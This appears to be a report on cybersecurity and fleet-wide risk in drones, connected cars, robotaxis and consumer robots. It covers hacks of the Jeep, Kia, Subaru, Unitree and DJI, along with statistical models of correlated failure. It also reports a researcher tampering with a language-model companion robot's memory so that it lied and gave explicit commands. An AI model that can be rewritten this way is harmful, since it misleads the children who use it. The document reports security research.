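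### How many drones does Ukraine lose to jamming?

The war in Ukraine provides evidence of interference on a far larger scale, but the figures are less precise than they look. In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reported that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. UAS Vision noted that this figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers. RUSI described Russian electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals, as a critical part of Russia's tactics, with about one major system for every 10 kilometres of front.

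Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia* attributed these losses to electronic warfare and other counter-drone weapons together, though people often quote the number as the toll of jamming alone. Later figures also combine jamming with other causes. *Engines of war* cites a RUSI finding that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view strike drones, which a pilot steers by live video, fail to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the target's location. Jamming surely explains some of these failures, but so do bad flying, nets, guns and dead batteries.

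Ukraine interferes with Russian drones too. Russia raised its launches of long-range Shahed drones from about 200 a week in September 2024 to more than 1,000 a week by March 2025, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, and often lost more than 75% of them. Ukraine could not shoot at them all, so it relied increasingly on electronic warfare to make them miss. This saves expensive interceptor missiles, but diverted drones may still cause damage where they come down.

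By August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry claimed to have neutralised more than 260,000 Russian drones since January. That total covers every method of stopping a drone, and UK Defence Journal (2026) warned against equating it with the loss figures from Ukraine's General Staff, which come from a different reporting system. None of these sources gives a reliable share for jamming alone, but together they leave little doubt that armies use jamming routinely and that it works.

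### The Gaskar intrusion

In July 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency and two volunteer hacker groups claimed to have broken into Gaskar Group, a Russian drone manufacturer. According to The Record's *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier* (2025), they said they had destroyed terabytes of technical data, disabled the company's accounting and production software and passed drone designs and source code to Ukraine's armed forces. The hackers also said they had disrupted the building's security system, forcing staff to set off the fire alarm to unlock the doors. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intel paralyzes operations of one of largest drone manufacturers in Russia* cites Ukrainian intelligence sources who put the stolen and destroyed data at 47 terabytes, including 10 terabytes of backups.

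Gaskar acknowledged only "an attempted attack" and said that its facilities had kept working. The Record could not verify the Ukrainian claims, and both sides had reasons to distort the facts. The published samples of stolen data, such as apparent scans of employees' passports, support the claim of a break-in better than the claim that "thousands of drones" would not reach the front.

Even if every Ukrainian claim is true, the attack hit a factory's computers, much like the one on Jaguar Land Rover, and did not change any drone's course. The stolen source code could matter more in the long run if it helps Ukraine find flaws in drones that Russia already flies. Earlier that month, hackers came closer to the drones themselves by breaching a service that distributes drone software.

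### Jamming at home

In the clearest civilian cases of 2026, the authorities did the jamming. In July the UK's Civil Aviation Authority warned pilots and other airspace users of a "dramatic increase" in jamming by the military and police (sUAS News, *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace*, 2026). The main cause was the spread of drones and the rush to deploy defences against them. Jamming is hard to confine to one target, so jamming one suspicious drone can also disrupt other aircraft nearby.

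The crash of a crewed plane illustrates the risk that GPS jamming may pose to drones. On 14 May 2026 a small medical aircraft crashed into a mountainside near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing four people. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, reported that the military had been jamming GPS in the area and had warned pilots to expect it. Federal investigators have not yet determined the cause, and the deaths should not be attributed to jamming, because experts said that the crew should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight. A delivery drone that navigated only by GPS would not have had those alternatives.

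### Drones that need no pilot

To get around jamming, some drones carry a computer that can recognise and follow a target after the radio link fails. *Engines of war* notes that builders can add chips for this even to cheap, mass-produced drones. Both armies in Ukraine have good reason to try this, since small drones carrying explosives now account for around 80% of battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent.

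DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that a Russian drone with a small commercial AI computer chose its own target on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It is easier to prove from wreckage that a drone carried such a computer than to prove what the computer decided. But this computer was unencrypted, so whoever recovered it may have been able to study its software.

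This kind of autonomy makes a drone harder to jam, but its operator has to trust the software much more. Without a live link, no pilot can see that the drone is heading for the wrong building and turn it around, so the operator has to rely on the software working properly and not having been tampered with. False position signals can still mislead the drone unless it can find its way by camera or some other independent means.

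The supplier becomes more important for the same reason. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a survey of drone security, warns that an attacker can run malicious code on a drone that accepts unsigned updates. It adds that tampering during manufacture or distribution is hard to detect without strict supply-chain control. An operator usually notices jamming within seconds, but a change made at the factory could go unnoticed in thousands of drones. That worry is one reason for US limits on foreign-made models.

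## What has been done to connected cars and robotaxis?

Cars have far fewer recorded malicious attacks than drones. Researchers have taken control of a moving car and of carmakers' servers, but they reported the flaws and the carmakers fixed them. In the best-known malicious incident, in Moscow in 2022, the attackers placed false taxi orders without hacking any cars. Robotaxis have also blocked city streets several times with no attacker involved.

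### The Jeep outside St. Louis

In July 2015 the journalist Andy Greenberg drove a Jeep Cherokee along a highway outside St. Louis while two researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, interfered with it from miles away. *Wired Jeep hack* (Hackett, 2015) recounts that they turned up the radio and the air conditioning and then cut the transmission, which briefly left Greenberg stranded as a lorry went past. Greenberg had agreed to this for an article in Wired, but the drivers around him hadn't, and many people called the stunt reckless. Hackett thought a test track would have been safer, and that the row was distracting people from the main finding that carmakers did not properly isolate a car's critical systems from each other.

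University researchers had already interfered with a car's brakes and engine in 2010, and did it remotely a year later. Miller and Valasek then attacked a Ford and a Toyota, but with physical access to the cars. Toyota replied that it focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the vehicle and believed its systems were "robust and secure". *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) explains that the pair bought the Jeep to answer this objection. They chose it partly for its large attack surface and many computer-controlled functions, and partly because they could afford it.

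The weak point was the car's radio, which had its own mobile connection. The Register's *Crazy Chrysler security hole* (2015) reported that the system accepted outside connections without requiring a login. The radio also shared networks with the small computers that control the brakes, steering and engine, so the researchers could reach those computers through it. According to Claims Journal (2016), they could change the Jeep's speed and control its brakes, transmission and windscreen wipers. They could also turn the steering wheel, but only at low speed.

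Some of the Jeep's design did resist them. When the brake computer received contradictory messages about whether to brake, it switched off the collision-prevention feature instead of acting on the false ones, which made the Jeep harder to fool than the Toyota had been.

### Why the repair came on a memory stick

The researchers told Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, about the first flaw in October 2014, and in May 2015 they warned that an attacker could reach it over the mobile network. The company released corrected software on 16 July 2015, five days before Wired published its article. But it could not update these cars over the air, so owners had to download the software onto a memory stick or visit a dealer, and many would never have heard about the update.

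On 24 July Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles and promised to post each owner a memory stick. Claims Journal (2015) called it the first recall prompted by cybersecurity concerns. It also reported that the company had waited 18 months to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, about the flaw. If that is right, the company knew of a weakness before the researchers' first report. Fiat Chrysler said it had been working on a fix and did not consider the problem a safety defect. Its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), repeats this position and describes the recall as voluntary.

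The filing also argues that an attack required "extensive technical knowledge" and physical access to a vehicle. The research did require both, since Miller and Valasek spent a long time taking their own Jeep apart. But after that, they could attack other people's cars without going near them.

The fastest repair came from Sprint, the mobile carrier, which blocked the connection on its own network within days of the article. This ended long-distance attacks on every affected car at once, without any change to the cars. According to the filing, the remaining risk came from wireless connections with a range of about 30 metres, and only for the roughly 3% of owners who paid for a mobile hotspot in the car.

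Repairing the cars took far longer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that 38% of the recalled vehicles had been repaired, or turned out not to need it, by the first report in October 2015. That rose to 68% in January 2016 and almost 99% in July 2017, which still left about 19,000 vehicles. This is a very good result for a recall but a poor one for a security flaw whose details were public from the first summer. Without Sprint's help, hundreds of thousands of drivers would have been exposed for months.

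NHTSA spent five months checking whether other carmakers' radios had the same flaw and found it only in Fiat Chrysler's. Associated Press' *Feds* (2016) adds that the regulator investigated 30 consumer complaints and could not confirm that hackers had caused any of the reported problems, so the Jeep case remains a demonstration, though an unusually dangerous one.

### From the car to the maker's server

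Miller and Valasek said the Jeep attack took three years of research. An intruder on a carmaker's server can skip much of that work, because the server already has permission to send commands to the cars. Some European transport operators have worried for the same reason that a manufacturer could disable their buses remotely.

The clearest early example is a flaw in Tesla's servers that a researcher reported in March 2017 and the public learned about in 2020. Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* describes how Jason Hughes, who sold parts from salvaged Teslas, combined several small flaws in the company's network to gain access to "Mothership", the server through which Tesla exchanged commands and data with its cars. He could then pose as any car in the fleet by using its identification number, which he could look up in another Tesla database.

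Hughes could then locate a car, read its data and send it commands. He told Electrek's reporter exactly where the reporter's own Model S was. On the phone, he asked Tesla's head of software security for the number of a nearby car in California. From his home in North Carolina, Hughes then moved that car with Summon, a feature that lets owners move an empty car a few dozen feet forwards or backwards. Electrek does not report how many cars he could reach, but Tesla had delivered roughly 200,000 by then.

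Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours and the others within days. It paid Hughes $50,000, several times its usual maximum. This account comes largely from Hughes, but the size of the payment suggests Tesla took his report seriously.

In early 2026 a Tesla vice president, Lars Moravy, told a US Senate committee that nobody had ever been able to take over control of the company's vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* replied that Hughes had, and that researchers from the Chinese company Tencent had operated a Model S's brakes from 12 miles away in 2016, using a flaw that Tesla patched within 10 days. Moravy could accurately have said that no criminal was known to have done it. He may have been thinking of steering a car at speed, which Hughes could not do, but a stranger who can move an empty car out of its parking space also has some control over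 it.

The Kia attack of 2024 required even less information about the victim, just the car's number plate. *Hacking Kia*, by Sam Curry, describes how he and several other researchers could take over a car's remote functions in about 30 seconds. Kia's website for dealers had let them register as a dealership. They could then find the car, unlock it, start it and sound its horn, and on some models use its cameras. They could also see the owner's name, address, email and phone number. The attack worked whether or not the owner had paid for Kia's connected service, and the owner received no notification.

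A stranger could probably have unlocked a good deal fewer cars than there were Kias on the road, although SecurityWeek put the number at risk in the millions and Curry wrote that the flaw affected "pretty much any Kia vehicle made after 2013". In Curry's table of models, nearly all the cars from 2022 onwards accepted the full set of basic commands, but on many from 2018 and 2019 the researchers could only find the location, and on many others they could do nothing.

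Curry reported the flaw on 11 June 2024 and sent several reminders. On 14 August, Kia replied that it had fixed the problem and was testing the repair. Kia found no sign that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. That is reassuring, but nine weeks is a long time to leave a flaw that would have let a stalker find out where someone parks at night.

Subaru acted much faster, fixing a flaw about 16 hours after it was reported. Curry explains in *Hacking Subaru*, published in January 2025, that he and Shubham Shah got into the staff website for Starlink, Subaru's connected car service, in November 2024. They had first tried the customer app and found it well protected. The staff site let an outsider reset an employee's password without proving who they were, and its second login check did not block access.

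The site covered all of Subaru's connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, though Curry gives no total. An intruder could start, stop, lock or unlock a car and see up to a year of its past locations, accurate to within five metres. Curry tested this on his mother's 2023 Impreza and found about 1,600 recorded locations. He also unlocked a friend's car with her permission, and she received no warning.

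Anyone with a Subaru staff login could see much the same data. Curry points out that a young employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a driver in California without raising an alarm, because that is part of the job. Fixing the password reset kept strangers out but didn't reduce how much each employee could see. A dishonest employee, or a criminal who tricked an employee into revealing a password, might have been able to get the data without exploiting a software flaw.

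The Kia and Subaru flaws did not let the researchers control steering or braking, so the Jeep demonstration is still more frightening for a driver. But the server flaws gave access to far more cars with far less effort, and drivers could do nothing to protect themselves. A maker can, however, repair a server for every customer at once, without mailing out updates on memory sticks.

### False orders in Moscow

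Attackers have disrupted a ride service without tampering with its cars. On the morning of 1 September 2022, somebody placed many false orders with Yandex Taxi, a large Russian ride-hailing service, sending drivers to the same part of Moscow's Fili district. The journalist Michael Behr reported that the taxis backed up traffic towards Kutuzovsky Prospekt, an already busy main road.

Reports differ on the scale. Carscoops, a car news site, repeated a claim that the attackers had sent "all available cars" to Fili. Yandex said "several dozen drivers" were affected and, in a statement quoted by the taxi trade publication TaxiPoint, that they had spent about 40 minutes in traffic jams. The company had a reason to play the attack down, but its figure is easier to believe, since sending all of Moscow's available taxis to Fili would have caused a much longer jam. Yandex said it would settle the question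 of compensation for the drivers and had improved its detection of false orders. The hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility.

The ordering system had not detected that the requests were fake, and the drivers followed the app's instructions. A human driver who sees thirty other taxis in the same street can cancel the job and leave, which probably kept the jam short. A robotaxi can do this only if its software detects the problem or someone at the company intervenes.

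### Robotaxis that stopped by themselves

The largest robotaxi standstills have had ordinary causes. Wired reported that in June 2022 nearly 60 cars run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, stopped around San Francisco over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server. Some stopped in pedestrian crossings. In August 2023 about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the city's North Beach district for roughly 15 minutes, and the company blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival.

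On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and many traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes first sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that requests came in faster than its staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

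Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. City officials had asked people to stay off the streets to leave room for emergency crews, so the company directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in groups. Waymo's account did not include how many cars had stopped or whether any had delayed an ambulance or fire engine. The company promised an update that would give the cars information about power cuts in their area so that they would need to send fewer requests.

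Stopping and requesting help is sensible when one car can't determine how to proceed, but when hundreds do so at once, they can block a city. Engineers usually call this a common-cause failure, in which many machines fail at once for the same reason. The Atlanta blockage described earlier was different, because it happened when too many empty cars went to one neighbourhood.

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had already recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its crews' way. Most involved a single car in the wrong place rather than a fleet-wide stop. A fleet-wide stop during an earthquake or a large fire would be much more serious, because crews would meet stopped cars on several routes.

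### Would UN Regulation 155 have caught the server flaws?

UN Regulation 155, the main international rule on car cybersecurity, took effect in January 2021. Countries that apply it approve a new type of vehicle only if its maker meets two conditions. First, the maker must have a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a cyber security management system. Such a system is a set of procedures for finding, assessing, testing and handling security risks from a vehicle's design until the end of its life. Second, the maker must show that it has applied those procedures to that type of vehicle by assessing its risks, adding protections and testing them. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates.

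The EU has required this for new types of car since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because the old design did not comply with the rule. The United States does not apply the regulation. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the separate US rule on connected vehicles restricts Chinese and Russian technology.

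The regulation would probably have caught the Jeep's flaw. An assessor would have seen that the car's radio had a mobile connection and a route to the brakes, and even a basic test should have shown that the radio accepted connections from strangers. The maker would have had to explain this before selling the car.

The regulation is weaker on servers. Its list of threats includes attacks on vehicles through a maker's servers, both by intruders from the internet and by staff who abuse their access, which describes the Tesla, Kia and Subaru cases quite well. But the remedy it lists is little more than a general instruction to apply security controls to those servers. Nobody has to try to break into each of a company's websites before the authority approves a car, and the approval process may not cover a dealers' website in another country.

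Kia and Subaru provide some evidence of this. Both were selling new models in the EU in 2024, so they almost certainly held certificates when Curry and his colleagues got in. The test is imperfect because the weak websites mainly served drivers outside Europe, and a company may run its regional services separately. Still, certification evidently did not lead either company to find flaws that a few outsiders found in their spare time.

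Another difficulty is that an authority approves a type of car once and renews the maker's certificate every few years, while programmers can change a website every day. Curry similarly compares carmakers to Meta, which could accidentally make Facebook accounts vulnerable with a single code change.

Defenders of the regulation can reply that it was meant to be more than an inspection. Makers must keep watching for attacks after a car is on the road, deal with new flaws within a "reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year. The authority can withdraw the certificate of a company that doesn't. This is probably the part of the regulation that helps most with server flaws, because it gives companies a reason to have staff ready when a researcher reports one. But it sets no deadline in days, so Kia could perhaps have defended its nine weeks as reasonable.

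The regulation would not have prevented the San Francisco standstill, because no attacker was involved. It also places its duties on the vehicle's manufacturer, while a robotaxi service may buy its cars from another company and run them from its own servers. It applies to road vehicles such as cars, vans, lorries and buses, so warehouse robots and delivery drones can be sold without meeting it.

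## How can one flaw reach a whole fleet?

The carmakers' server flaws exposed many cars at once because all the cars relied on the same servers. Robots in a fleet can share a weakness in four main ways. They may all contain the same secret, such as a built-in key. Their server may fail to check who owns which robot. A hacked robot could attack its neighbours over a wireless link. The robots may also run identical software with the same bugs. Researchers have found examples of all four since 2025, but they usually tested only one or two robots, so most claims about whole fleets are partly inference.

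### A thousand robots and a 1% risk

Suppose that an operator has 1,000 robots and that each has a 1% chance per year of falling to an attacker. If the failures are independent, so that losing one robot doesn't make losing another more likely, the operator will lose 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 robots in an average year. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year strays from that average, is

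$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 3.1$$

In most years the operator would lose between 4 and 16 robots. With 20 spares, it would run short less than once in 500 years.

Now suppose the only danger is one flaw shared by all 1,000 robots, which an attacker has a 1% chance of exploiting each year. The average loss is still ten robots a year, but the operator loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and the whole fleet in the other. The standard deviation is now about 99.5. The 20 spares don't help because they have the same flaw. This is a shared-cause failure, like the one that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

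Most real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If $n$ is the number of robots, $p$ the yearly risk to each and $\rho$ the correlation between any two robots' failures, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

$$\sigma^2 = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

A correlation of 0 means the robots fail independently, and a correlation of 1 means a single shared flaw makes them all fail together. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation of yearly losses from 3.1 to about 10.4 robots in a fleet of 1,000. In a fleet of 100,000, which would lose 1,000 robots a year on average, it raises the standard deviation from about 31 to nearly 1,000. A larger fleet therefore doesn't smooth out a shared risk the way more customers smooth out an insurer's ordinary claims.

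The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has enough records of attacks on robots to estimate the real figure. The formula also treats attacks as random, but attackers choose their targets. A flaw that gives access to a million robots is worth more effort to them than one that gives access to ten, so the yearly chance of an attack probably rises with the size of the fleet.

Someone who owns one robot faces the same 1% risk in both cases and gains nothing by paying extra for a robot that shares less with other robots. The difference matters to a hospital or a city that depends on many robots working on the same day.

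### One key for every robot

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in robots from the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) listed the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. Recorded Future later added the R1.

The weakness was in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect a new robot to Wi-Fi. The robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages, but Unitree had built the keys into the robots' software. Anyone with the keys could pose as an authorised user of a robot within Bluetooth range, then use another flaw to gain root access.

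A built-in key is convenient for a manufacturer, since the factory can load the same software onto every robot and doesn't have to keep track of separate keys. But the key stays secret only as long as nobody extracts it from any of the robots sold. If each owner has a chance $q$ of extracting and publishing it, the chance that at least one of $n$ owners does so is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 10,000 robots each have a different owner, and each owner has a one in 10,000 chance of publishing the keys, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Makris had already posted Unitree's keys on the social network X in July.

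The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris said an attacker could also install hidden software that stole data and blocked later updates, making the robot much harder to repair. He was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2. He said the researchers had tried to warn the force before publishing but received no answer.

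The researchers first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree said it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. The statement, as IEEE Spectrum quoted it, gave no version number, so owners could not use it to check whether their robot was safe. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advised them to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. He added that owners would have to hack their own robot "to secure it for real", which would be difficult for a police force.

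Makris wondered whether Unitree had introduced such flaws deliberately or through sloppy development, and called both possibilities "equally bad". Carelessness seems more likely, because a deliberate back door that any competent hobbyist can open would be of limited use to whoever built it.

### Servers that do not check ownership

Giving each robot its own key or certificate solves the shared-secret problem only if the server also limits what each robot can do. Similarly, giving every hotel guest a different key card doesn't secure the rooms if each card opens all of them. Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which determines what they may do.

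The drone maker DJI had this kind of problem with its Romo robot vacuum. According to Fortune (2026), Sammy Azdoufal, who later examined Energize Lab's robots, wanted to steer his new Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and obtained the digital token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

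Azdoufal could watch through the vacuums' cameras, turn on their microphones and see floor plans of strangers' homes. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he also watched in real time as a journalist's vacuum cleaned the journalist's living room. The main danger was to privacy, because a vacuum cleaner carries a camera into bedrooms but is too small and slow to do much physical harm.

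Azdoufal reported the flaw to The Verge, a technology news site, and DJI fixed it. The patches were automatic, according to Tatar's *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (2026).

The Romo case is stronger evidence of fleet-wide reach than most, because the servers gave Azdoufal access to thousands of other people's machines. Few researchers produce such evidence, because doing so means accessing robots they don't own. A careful researcher buys two robots and uses one to attack the other, which avoids other people's robots but is weaker evidence about the rest of the fleet.

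A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found that each Shark robot vacuum had its own digital certificate for connecting to Amazon's cloud service, but the certificates' permissions were much too broad. He bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to take control of the other. On models with the necessary hardware, an intruder could also have seen the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a security tester who called the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

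To estimate how many vacuums the flaw might affect, tokay0 watched one region of Amazon's cloud for 24 hours. He saw the serial numbers of more than 1.5 million Shark devices, and about 674,000 of those devices sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. Modern Robotics explains that he had only seen these devices on the network, though Rogerson's description of them as "responding to a command probe" could suggest that he had taken them over. The only vacuum he took control of was his own, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

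The 674,000 figure is still a useful estimate of how many vacuums an attacker might have reached, but it could be too high or too low. Some of the vacuums that replied may not have been vulnerable, and one day of monitoring in one region would have missed vacuums that were switched off or connected elsewhere. The inference from two vacuums to many is fairly strong because SharkNinja, Shark's maker, set the faulty permissions centrally, so an attacker would not have needed a different method for each vacuum.

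SharkNinja was slow to act. Tokay0 said that he reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and CyberInsider (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it that month. He published on 13 July, well after the customary 90 days. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that the flaw was still open and that the repair was entirely on the company's side of the cloud. By tokay0's account, SharkNinja patched it on 20 July, 141 days after his report but only a week after he published. The company told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026).

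Publicity seems to have determined how quickly SharkNinja acted, though the company may have been testing a repair for some time. Once ready, the repair protected all the affected vacuums without their owners having to install anything.

Energize Lab's Eiliko is a desktop companion robot that uses a language model to talks to its owner, often a child. The data Azdoufal could reach included more than 31,000 children's profiles and the 13 million conversations mentioned earlier, or about 190 per robot. The company's service had also built profiles of its users from what they said. TechSpot describes one of a 52-year-old woman, which recorded that she had difficulty trusting relatives and felt isolated, information that would be very useful to a fraudster.

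A reporter for The Verge bought an Eiliko, and Azdoufal changed its memory and the way it answered. The robot told the reporter that her parents had died in a car accident and that the Earth was flat. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit commands. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car.

Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to all 68,000 robots at once. This is plausible given how much of the fleet's data he could read, but read access does not prove that he could change every robot's behaviour, and the published test changed only the reporter's robot. TechSpot reported in October 2026 that Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure, so it is unclear what the company has fixed.

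### From one robot to the next

Robots can also pass an infection directly to each other. Makris and Finisterre warned in 2025 that a hacked Unitree robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help, creating a botnet, or network of hijacked machines. IEEE Spectrum's report on the warning did not mention a test.

On 27 August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain root access to the computer that controls the movements of Unitree's G1 EDU, a separate model from the ordinary G1. One of them started over Bluetooth, and in a small test Laflamme tried spreading it between two robots in one room. Nobody has confirmed whether the same flaws affect other Unitree models.

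This attack depended on a server error much like DJI's. The G1 EDU protected its Bluetooth set-up with key material specific to each robot, a clear improvement on the built-in keys of 2025. But according to The Hacker News, Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's key material to any valid Unitree account without checking that the account holder owned the robot.

How far an infection can travel depends on how many other robots each infected robot goes on to infect. Epidemiologists call this average number $R$. If $R$ is less than 1, an outbreak that starts with one robot will die out after infecting, on average, a total of

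$$\frac{1}{1-R}$$

robots, counting the first. That is two robots if $R$ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If $R$ is greater than 1, the outbreak can grow until there are few robots left to infect. With an $R$ of 2, the tenth round alone would add 1,024.

For Bluetooth, $R$ depends mainly on how close together people keep their robots. An infection couldn't spread within a university that has a single humanoid, but a warehouse where a hundred robots charge side by side would be close to ideal for spreading it. Laflamme's test is good evidence that one G1 EDU could infect another, but it involved only two robots, so it can't provide a value for $R$.

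In July 2026, before Laflamme published, Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service. Laflamme said this broke the exact method he had demonstrated. Unitree could therefore stop this kind of spread centrally. It could not have done so with the 2025 flaw, because an attacker with the built-in keys did not need to contact a server. In that respect the older flaw was better suited to a worm, although nobody has publicly shown a worm spreading through it.

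Even after the server fix, someone could still attack a robot using an account linked to it or key material obtained before the fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that a repaired version of the robot's own software existed. Modern Robotics later reported that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version is said to block the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it himself. He praised Unitree's security team for its quick response, though the company had stopped answering researchers a year earlier. Unitree paid him $6,700 in rewards.

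### Identical software

Robots that have no contact with each other and use different servers can still fail together if they run the same software. Of the four Unitree models in the UniPwn disclosure, two walk on four legs and two walk on two. But according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the Spanish agency's entry for one of the flaws, all Unitree models use software derived from a single codebase, MIT Cheetah, with two main branches, one for the G1 humanoid and one for the Go2 dog. The entry names version 1.4.4 for the humanoids and 1.1.8 for the dogs. The mistake appeared in both branches because it was in how the robots join a Wi-Fi network, which doesn't depend on how many legs they have.

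INCIBE gives the flaw a CVSS severity score of 7.3 out of 10. The score measures the flaw's effect on an affected system, not how many systems share it. A bug would get the same base score in one laboratory robot as in 100,000 delivery robots. A security team that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first may therefore leave a flaw shared by many robots until later, even though it poses a bigger risk.

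One possible remedy is to buy different kinds of robots. Suppose the operator with 1,000 robots replaces half of them with a second make, and each make has its own flaw with a 1% yearly chance of an attack. The average loss is still ten robots a year. The yearly chance of losing at least half the fleet roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%, but the chance of losing all of it falls from 1% to 0.01%. A hospital that can manage with 500 robots but not with none should prefer the mixed fleet.

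This calculation works only if the two makes are separate, and a buyer may not be able to tell whether they are. The ROS flaw in MiR's robots also affected robots from Enabled Robotics and UVD Robots, so a hospital that had bought from all three to reduce its risk would have gained little protection from that flaw. Two makes may also rely on the same cloud provider. Running two systems also costs more, because staff have to learn both and install two sets of updates, and any update they forget adds a risk.

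Manufacturers also have good reasons to keep software identical across their robots. They can find a bug once and fix it everywhere, whereas a company with twenty versions may stop updating the older ones. Over-the-air updates make fixes easier to distribute, and a digital signature on each update helps keep outsiders from sending their own. But if the manufacturer signs a faulty update, every robot that installs it receives the same fault.

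Robots of the same model also usually send their data to the same places, because they run identical software. In September 2025 Alias Robotics tested a Unitree G1 and found that it was constantly connected to external servers. According to a brief on the tests, also titled *Cybersecurity AI*, the robot sent sensor data and information about its condition without the user's explicit consent. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that the servers were in China and that the data could include sound, images and maps of the robot's surroundings.

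Unitree does not appear to have answered this finding directly. Its statement of 29 September mentioned "network-related issues" that users had discovered, which may have referred to it, but the quoted text did not explain what the robots sent or why. Many makers collect data from their machines to diagnose faults, so the connections alone don't prove that Unitree was spying. The lack of consent is a problem even if the purpose was innocent. If other G1s behave the same way, an intruder on those servers might be able to see data from many robots. The intruder wouldn't necessarily be able to steer them, since a server that receives data doesn't always have permission to send commands.

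### What the December 2026 database counts

The database of flaws described earlier is the broadest recent attempt to measure the problem. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the large annual hacker conference DEF CON, made it. The group's first analysis uses records up to 16 November 2026, and Modern Robotics reports the main results.

| Measure | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
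| Robot flaw usable over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaw with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |

The second figure is probably the most relevant to fleets. An attack that needs a password or a careless click may fail on many of its targets. Without those requirements, it can work on every robot the attacker can reach. The 79.1% is less informative about robots because the 1,134 records also cover drones and AI software, and only 255 are specific to robots.

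Among the other 20.9% of records, only eight describe flaws that require touching a machine. Many of the remaining 229 probably describe flaws that an attacker can use only after gaining some access to the system.

Some of the other half of the robot flaws may also have been fixed, because makers may repair flaws quietly. It can be hard to judge whether a flaw is fixed. With Unitree's version 1.5.5.0, for example, the maker had released a fix, but the researcher who found the flaw hadn't checked it. The 49.8% figure also doesn't measure how many owners have installed the fixes.

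Mayoral Vilches and colleagues argued in 2019 that general vulnerability databases held too little information about robots, and that this information was biased. A specialised database should help with the shortage but may not remove the bias, because researchers still study the robots they can afford. Mayoral Vilches says Unitree's robots get attention mainly because they are cheap and easy to buy.

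VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Robotic Hacking Community "vendor-neutral", but VicOne's commercial interest could still bias the group's judgement of which flaws might have serious physical effects. This possible bias matters less for the individual records, which others can check.

For anyone worried about fleets, the most serious limit is that each record counts one flaw, however many machines have it. A flaw in one research arm and a flaw in hundreds of thousands of vacuums each add one to the total. Server flaws may not appear at all, because a company can fix its own server overnight without updating any product or telling anyone. CyberInsider reports that tokay0 had to seek a public identification number for the Shark flaw himself, after the 90 days had passed.

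## Does control by AI models add new risks?

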